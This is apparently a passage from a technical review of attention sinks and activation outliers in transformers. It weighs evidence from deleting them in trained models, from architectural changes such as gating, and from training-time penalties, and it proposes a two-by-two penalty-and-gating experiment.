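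The outliers disappeared only when Park and colleagues also changed the architecture. They replaced RMSNorm's separate gains with one gain shared by all channels, and they added a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output. With only one of these changes, kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on the change, but with both it fell to 0.04. The average benchmark score was 41.4, compared with 41.5 for Adam, and perplexity was slightly better (11.2 versus 11.4). Training took about 2% longer. The two added matrices can be merged into the neighbouring weights after training, but they change how the model learns during training, so the method combines suppression with architectural removal.

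The full recipe prevented outliers throughout a training run of one trillion tokens. With 4-bit weights and activations, the resulting model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while an Adam-trained model of the same size and training length averaged 26.5.

Using a threshold like Gu and colleagues', Park and colleagues found that attention sinks survived in the outlier-free model, where some heads still concentrated their attention on the first tokens. Most other tokens had strongly negative scores in the Adam-trained model, while scores in the outlier-free model were more evenly balanced around zero. This difference doesn't affect softmax as long as the gaps between scores are the same.

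The sink heads in the outlier-free model spread the size of their queries and keys over many channels. If 128 channels each contribute 1 to a dot product, the scaled score is 11.3, close to the score an ordinary sink needs among 1,000 keys. Attention scores can therefore differ widely without outliers, contrary to the last step in Bondarenko and colleagues' explanation of how null operations lead to outliers. Park and colleagues did not report how many heads had a sink in each model, so sinks may have become more or less common.

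Constraints on the weights can also reduce outliers in a model that already has them. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, fine-tuned image encoders with a penalty on the largest singular values $\sigma_i$ of selected weight matrices:

$$\frac{\omega}{n+1}\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,n+1}, \qquad n>1.$$

Ordinary weight decay corresponds to $n=1$ and pulls a singular value of 10.8 down 10.8 times as hard as a singular value of 1. With $n=2$, the ratio is 117. The method applies this pull only to layers where a few singular values account for most of the largest activation. In one layer of SigLIP2, an image encoder, one singular value accounted for 93% of the largest activation.

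In tests by Chavan and colleagues, the penalty greatly reduced the outliers and raised the ImageNet accuracy of encoders stored in 4 bits by up to 7%. Fine-tuning with Muon left large outliers in place, so changing the optimiser seems to be a poor remedy once they have formed. Because the method starts from pretrained encoders, it cannot show whether pretraining needed the outliers. It does show that outliers can be made much smaller gradually, even though deleting such values abruptly often ruins a model. The reported results cover activations and accuracy, and give no evidence about sinks.

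### How both sets of results could be right

A cap of 100 made a model diverge, yet activations in penalised models stayed below 20, so size alone cannot explain the divergence. In a pre-norm model, shrinking the embeddings and every block's output by a factor of 100 leaves each block's normalised input practically unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Rescaling Qiu and colleagues' ordinary model this way would reduce its largest activation from 6,000 to 60. Good solutions therefore existed under the cap, but training didn't reach them.

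The results probably differed because of the form of suppression. Liang and colleagues' penalty produces a gradient that grows with the cube of an activation, so it steers the model away from large values long before they become extreme. A cap has no effect until an activation reaches it, and then it cuts off both the value and its gradient. The models also differed in design and learning rate, and nobody has compared a cap with a penalty in the same model.

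The penalty must have narrowed the gap between the largest activations and the rest, rather than only shrinking them all together. Liang and colleagues rounded the activations of their 350-million-parameter models to 8 bits, using one scale for each layer's activations. Perplexity rose only from 15.18 to 16.28 in the penalised model, but from 16.77 to 1,451 in the model trained without the penalty. The penalised model's activations peaked near 19, which puts the 8-bit levels about 0.15 apart, so any activations much smaller than that would have become zero.

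Moderate outliers can still rescale features. In a 1,024-channel vector, one activation of 15 among entries of 0.3 accounts for 71% of the squared length and shrinks the others by almost half. The penalty barely affects an activation of that size. Outliers may therefore still have rescaled features in Liang and colleagues' models, even though those models had no massive activations.

A model with low kurtosis could still have a large component in its hidden states, spread across many channels instead of concentrated in one. An outlier of 78 in one of 2,048 channels has the same length as entries of about 1.7 in all of them. The spread-out version could give a kurtosis near zero and still hold most of the squared length, and the next weight matrices could learn to ignore its direction. It is not known whether Park and colleagues' model does this. Measuring how much of each hidden state lies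 along the direction most common among the hidden states would help to find out, because that measure does not depend on the choice of channels.

The two sides also suppress different things. In an ungated model, a cap limits both the massive activations at the first token and the residual sinks, while the heads still rely on ordinary softmax. In a gated model, the same cap does almost no harm. There is good evidence that models can do without extreme values in single channels if the suppression is gradual or the model has another way to rescale. The experiments do not fully support the paper's subtitle, which calls outlier-driven rescaling essential for training, but results from the less harmful methods have not shown that models can do without rescaling either.

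### Penalising attention to the first token

None of these methods acts directly on the attention weights. A brief literature search found no experiment that penalises a language model's attention to its first token during pretraining. Ran-Milo's theorem makes a prediction about such an experiment, and penalising activations does not test it, because sinks can persist without outliers. Fesser and colleagues' penalty on shared attention output is fairly close, but they used it in image encoders and artificial tasks, and combined it with a new pathway that could perform the sink's function.

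The nearest result in language models comes from Rizwan and colleagues, whose small models lost most of their sink when they had to predict only the final answer. Average first-token attention was about 5% in all three runs and no more than 6.7% in any layer. But this change removes most of the predictions that a sink might help with, whereas a penalty would leave the task unchanged and add to the loss when a sink forms.

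A direct penalty could take the average attention $\alpha_1^{(h)}$ that each of $N$ heads gives to the first token and add

$$\frac{\omega}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\alpha_1^{(h)}-0.3\big)$$

to the training loss. A model could satisfy this simply by using the second token or a comma as its sink. Gu and colleagues found that the sink's position depends strongly on the loss function and the training data, so such a move would be no surprise. The experiment would therefore have to track attention to every token, including each token's attention to itself, as well as the size of the heads' outputs. It would also need several penalty strengths, because a weak penalty might leave the sink in place and a very strong one might damage attention that has nothing to do with it.

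## Architectural removal and training-time suppression compared as evidence

Researchers mean at least three things when they call an attention sink or a massive activation necessary. They may mean that no model of a given class could do the task without it. They may mean that models without it exist, but training tends to produce models that have it. Or they may mean only that one trained model relies on it, so deleting it does damage. These claims are easy to confuse. Deleting a sink can damage a trained model even if the model could have learned to do the task without one.

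| Claim | What can support it | What can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No model of this class can do the task without the anomaly | A proof about the whole class | One model of the class that does the task without it |
| Training prefers solutions that have the anomaly | Repeated training runs, if equally good solutions without it exist | Repeated runs that usually end without it |
| This trained model relies on the anomaly | Deleting or overwriting it after training | A deletion that leaves the predictions intact |

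Ran-Milo explicitly separates the first two claims and offers the necessity theorem as evidence for the first. The theorem covers only softmax attention, and Ran-Milo notes that gated models work without sinks. Training runs alone could not have established this result, because even if a thousand runs all ended with a sink, a sink-free solution might exist that the optimiser never reached.

### Deleting the anomaly from a trained model

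In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations of two trained models at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the computation run as usual. The perplexities below are for Wikipedia text. Accuracy is the average of five multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 40%.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
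|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting as few as four massive activations to zero reduced the smaller model to guessing, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Fixing the massive activations at their averages over 100 texts did no harm either. The models therefore rely on these values being present, but not on any information they might carry about the text.

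Some of the damage from zeroing massive activations probably comes from the disruption rather than the loss of a function. Massive activations make RMSNorm shrink a token's ordinary entries to almost nothing. When they are zeroed, those entries can come out over 200 times larger, and the later layers receive a vector unlike any they received at that position during training.

The paper's abstract calls massive activations "indispensable bias terms". That is true of the trained LLaMA2 models. But the same team's small GPT-2 model with explicit key and value biases performed just as well without them, so massive activations were not necessary for training.

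Evicting the first tokens from memory is a similar test for sinks. Xiao and colleagues measured the perplexity of several models on long books while each model kept only a fixed number of tokens in memory. The columns show how many opening tokens each model kept along with the most recent ones.

| Model | None | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
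| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

All four models use softmax, yet evicting the first tokens raised Falcon's perplexity by about half and Llama's by a factor of 350. The damage evidently depends on how each model came to use those tokens, which the softmax constraint alone does not determine.

The models need some token that they have processed as the first, but it doesn't have to be one of the original opening tokens. In Llama-2-13B, perplexity was 5.40 with the original opening tokens, 5.60 with four line breaks in their place, and 5,158 with neither. Models also predict well if they discard everything old and reprocess the recent tokens as though the text began there. This is slow, but it gives the model a new first token.

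Xiao and colleagues also trained three models with 160 million parameters and repeated the eviction test.

| Model | None | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Off-by-one softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The models perform equally well with four opening tokens in memory, but with none, their perplexities range from 28 to 29,214. This damage probably doesn't measure how much a design needs a sink, because the highest perplexity belongs to off-by-one softmax, which Miller proposed to free heads from having to attend. However, Xiao and colleagues treat the extra 1 in its denominator as an empty opening token, so removing the opening tokens may have removed that too. The model with a learned sink token also fails badly without that token, so a model that always has a reliable place to put its attention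 can come to depend on it completely.

MIT HAN Lab calls the sink "a mechanism that every Transformer relies on", but the eviction results support that claim only for the models in these tables.

A model may also be able to unlearn its reliance. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studies channels of BERT with unusually large normalisation weights. These are not massive activations, but deleting them has a similar effect. The team fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then set two such channels to zero in every layer. This changed only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Zeroing two random channels left it at 84.5%. The difference is partly due to how the channels were chosen, because the team counts a channel as an outlier only if removing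 it does unusual damage. The paper also notes an earlier finding by Kovaleva and colleagues that BERT recovers fully if the channels are removed before fine-tuning, so a short period of further training was enough to make them dispensable.

Deletion can even point to the wrong part of a model. Fesser and colleagues used an artificial broadcasting task in which one token's content had to reach all the others. Replacing that token's value with one from another sequence made the output follow that sequence only when the swap was in the second layer. Yet zeroing the value raised the error more in the first layer, from 0.05 to 4.37, than in the second, where it rose to 3.07. Deletion alone would therefore suggest that the first layer matters more for carrying the message, when its value was needed for the computation but was not the message.

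The opposite mistake is to overlook a mechanism that was necessary during training but not afterwards. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small model whose first-layer heads contributed directly to its predictions early in training. By the end of training, removing that direct contribution lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Deleting a sink from a finished model therefore cannot show whether the sink helped the model to learn.

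### What a changed architecture can show

Testing claims about training requires retraining models, and most retraining experiments on sinks change the architecture. The main strategies in Su and colleagues' survey are gates, modified softmax functions and learnable attention biases, all of which alter what the model computes.

If a gated model predicts well without sinks, then gated attention suffices for the task. The result does not show that sinks are useless in ordinary models, because the gate may serve the same function. It also does not refute the claim that ordinary softmax models need sinks, since the gated model belongs to a different class.

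New components may also bring benefits unrelated to the anomaly. In Wang's experiments at 124 million parameters, adding a sink logit and a projection gate together lowered the loss by 0.0106, about twice as much as adding the sink logit alone. Anyone who had trained only the combined design could easily have credited the whole gain to removing the sink.

Encouraging sinks can improve a model too. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) tests two training methods that make the first token a sink in earlier layers, one by changing the attention mask and the other by changing the loss. In models with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the masking method outperformed gated attention on most tasks and suppressed extreme hidden-state values most effectively. With five times as much data, the advantage of gating shrank, while both sink-promoting methods remained effective. A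 gated model's better scores are therefore poor evidence that sinks do harm. These results don't prove that sinks help either, since changing the mask or loss can affect training in other ways.

A gate shared by all the heads reduces their outputs but leaves much of the sink in place. Rizwan and colleagues' conclusion from the gating experiments, that any change letting a head "spend less" than its full attention budget removes the sink, is therefore too broad. The gates that failed to remove the sink are more informative than those that succeeded, because they narrow down what the successful ones replaced.

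Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, changing the architecture to study a different mechanism. They wanted to know why language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and they suspected induction heads. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. After "A B … A", such a head predicts "B". This normally takes two layers, because a first-layer head must add information about each token to the token after it before a second-layer head can search for that information.

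Olsson and colleagues made the first step unnecessary by mixing each key with the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head. The key at "B" now contains part of the key for "A", so a single head can search for "A" and arrive at "B". If induction heads cause the improvement on later tokens, it should appear in one-layer models, which ordinarily show hardly any, and earlier in the training of deeper ones. Both predictions held.

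The experiment is valuable because the team could predict which models should change and when. Its weakness, common to architectural changes, is that mixed keys also let a head match pairs of tokens for other purposes. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They thought that deleting induction heads from trained small models gave much stronger evidence. That ranking makes sense for their question of what trained models use, but it would be wrong for the question of whether a model has to have induction heads at all.

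### What a penalty can show

Training-time suppression keeps the architecture fixed. If a penalised softmax model has no sink and predicts as well as an ordinary one, an ordinary model could have the same weights. A single such model would refute the claim that softmax models of that kind need a sink for the task. If ordinary training still reliably produced sinks, that would be good evidence that training is biased towards them. A gated model cannot support either conclusion, because its architecture is different.

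A harmful penalty is much harder to interpret. It adds an objective that competes with prediction and changes the optimiser's path, so a good solution without a sink may exist but be hard to reach from the usual starting point. For example, Qiu and colleagues' ungated models diverged under a tight activation cap, even though rescaled versions of the same models would have satisfied it. They write that this agrees with earlier findings that clipping outliers after training gives nearly random outputs. The two results are consistent, but the divergence concerns what training can reach, while clipping tests what a finished model relies on.

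The closest precedent for penalising attention comes from research on grammar. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied heads in BERT that attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the object of a verb. Earlier researchers had found such heads in trained models and shown that deleting them did more damage than deleting others. Chen and colleagues doubted that this showed the heads were essential. They compared the heads to a spandrel, the biological term for a trait that arises as a side effect, and to a vestigial organ that has lost its use but is too entangled with the rest of the body to remove cleanly.

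They added a term to BERT's training loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{MLM}} + \lambda\sum_i\;\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses attention between grammatically related words, and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two nearly identical sentences is acceptable, so guessing scores 0.50.

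| Grammatical attention | Loss | General language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT raised the loss by 0.25, but promoting it raised the loss by 0.62, so the loss alone doesn't show that BERT needs grammatical attention. Any strong interference with attention can evidently do harm, whether or not it removes something useful. The grammar scores are more specific evidence because they fell only with suppression, though the difference is only about twice its standard error.

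Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but it seems fairer to call it helpful for learning grammar. A score of 0.67 is well above guessing, and they acknowledge that the suppressed models eventually developed other ways to represent some of what they had lost. The penalty also discouraged attention to words that are often informative for reasons besides grammar.

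Sinks are more likely than BERT's syntactic attention to reappear elsewhere when suppressed. BERT cannot easily find a substitute for a word's grammatical neighbours, but almost any token that carries little information can serve as a sink. An unchanged loss is therefore evidence that sinks are unnecessary only if the researchers have looked for the same computation elsewhere in the model.

### A two-by-two experiment

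The two kinds of retraining have different weaknesses, so it would help to combine them. Researchers could train four versions of the same language model, using ordinary or gated attention, each with and without a penalty on sinks. The table gives a simplified version of what each view predicts.

| View | Ordinary | Ordinary, penalty | Gated | Gated, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax heads need sinks for null operations | Sinks | Sinks relocate, or prediction worsens | Few sinks, gates often nearly closed | Little or no cost |
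| Sinks also do something a gate cannot, such as broadcasting | Sinks | Sinks relocate, or prediction worsens | Some sinks remain, or their function moves | Prediction worsens, or the function moves |
| Sinks are by-products of training | Sinks | Sinks disappear at no cost | Sinks remain, unless the gate changes how training proceeds | No cost |

The account that sinks limit over-mixing makes the same predictions as the first row, since a gate can also keep heads dormant. It also predicts that the penalty should harm ordinary models more as depth and text length increase. Existing experiments cover only the two columns without a penalty. They show that gated models have few sinks, which is evidence against the simplest by-product account.

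If $L$ is the loss of each model, the difference between the cost of the penalty with and without gates is

$$I = \big(L_{\text{ordinary, penalty}}-L_{\text{ordinary}}\big)-\big(L_{\text{gated, penalty}}-L_{\text{gated}}\big).$$

Suppose the penalty raises the loss by 0.06 in the ordinary model and by 0.01 in the gated one. Then $I$ is 0.05, as one would expect if the penalty mainly blocked null operations and the gate restored them.

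Fesser and colleagues' image encoders come closest to this design. Adding their penalised pathway reduced ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points without a gate and by only 0.4 with one. The null-operation view predicts a difference in this direction, but the confounds in the comparison make it weak evidence, and the penalty did not target the concentration of attention. Qiu and colleagues' activation caps also did far less harm with gates, but the caps did not act on attention weights.

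A positive $I$ would still have an alternative explanation. A gated model has few sinks, so the penalty would hardly act on it. If the penalty harmed the ordinary model only by disturbing its training, the gated model would escape that harm too. One control, based on Chen and colleagues' reversed penalty, would be to train ordinary models with a reward for sinks, set to about the same strength as the penalty. If the reward did as much damage as the penalty, disturbance would be the more likely explanation. Another control would be a gate that never falls below 0.5, because it adds the same parameters as a full gate but leaves the sink in place.

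The penalty should come in two forms. One would act only on the first token and so leave the model free to relocate its sink. The other would act on the strongest sink in each of $N$ heads, wherever it is in the first half of a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\frac{\omega}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\;\max_{k\le T/2}\alpha_k^{(h)}-0.3\Big).$$

This ignores the second half because too few later tokens can attend to positions there for their averages to be reliable. If the first form is harmless and the second is not, the model probably needs a sink but not at any particular token.

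Even the second form would leave two routes to a null operation, which are attention by each token to itself and cancellation between heads. A simple measure of cancellation at position $i$ is

$$c_i=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_h o_i^{(h)}\big\rVert}{\sum_h\big\lVert o_i^{(h)}\big\rVert},$$

where $o_i^{(h)}$ is what head $h$ adds to the residual stream. Two heads that add (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have a combined output of length 2 and separate lengths that total 6.32, so $c_i$ is 0.32. Outputs in unrelated directions also give a ratio below one, so the useful comparison is between penalised and unpenalised models with the same number of heads. A clear fall would suggest that the heads had begun to cancel one another.

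The experiment needs several seeds per version, and Wang's results give a rough estimate of how many. With three seeds at 124 million parameters, the effect of a sink logit on the loss had a standard error of 0.0025. If the penalty's effect varies about as much from seed to seed, and independently in the ordinary and gated models, three seeds would give $I$ a standard error of about 0.0035. An $I$ of 0.01 would then be nearly three standard errors from zero. At 350 million parameters, the standard error of the sink logit's effect was 0.0084, so detecting the same $I$ at two standard errors would take about 17 seeds, or 68 runs for the four versions. Wang's runs at that size took 29 to 47 hours each.

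The smaller size is therefore a sensible place to start, provided the ordinary model has sinks to suppress. Wang's softmax model of that size had only a weak sink on its first token. Barbero and colleagues' small models would be a better starting point, since the ones whose input always began with a BOS marker had a sink on it in most heads. The researchers would also need to tune the learning rate separately for each version, because a rate that suits an ordinary model may disadvantage a penalised one.

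If a penalised softmax model matched the ordinary one without relocating its sinks, removing the penalty and continuing training would give more evidence about whether training favours sinks. If the sinks returned, training must favour them even in a model that already predicts well without them. The preference would seem to arise mainly early in training, before the model has settled on another solution, if they stayed away. The timing of the removal would matter, because in Chen and colleagues' experiments grammatical attention came back sooner and more strongly after a brief suppression, but its usual sharp rise never occurred after a long one.
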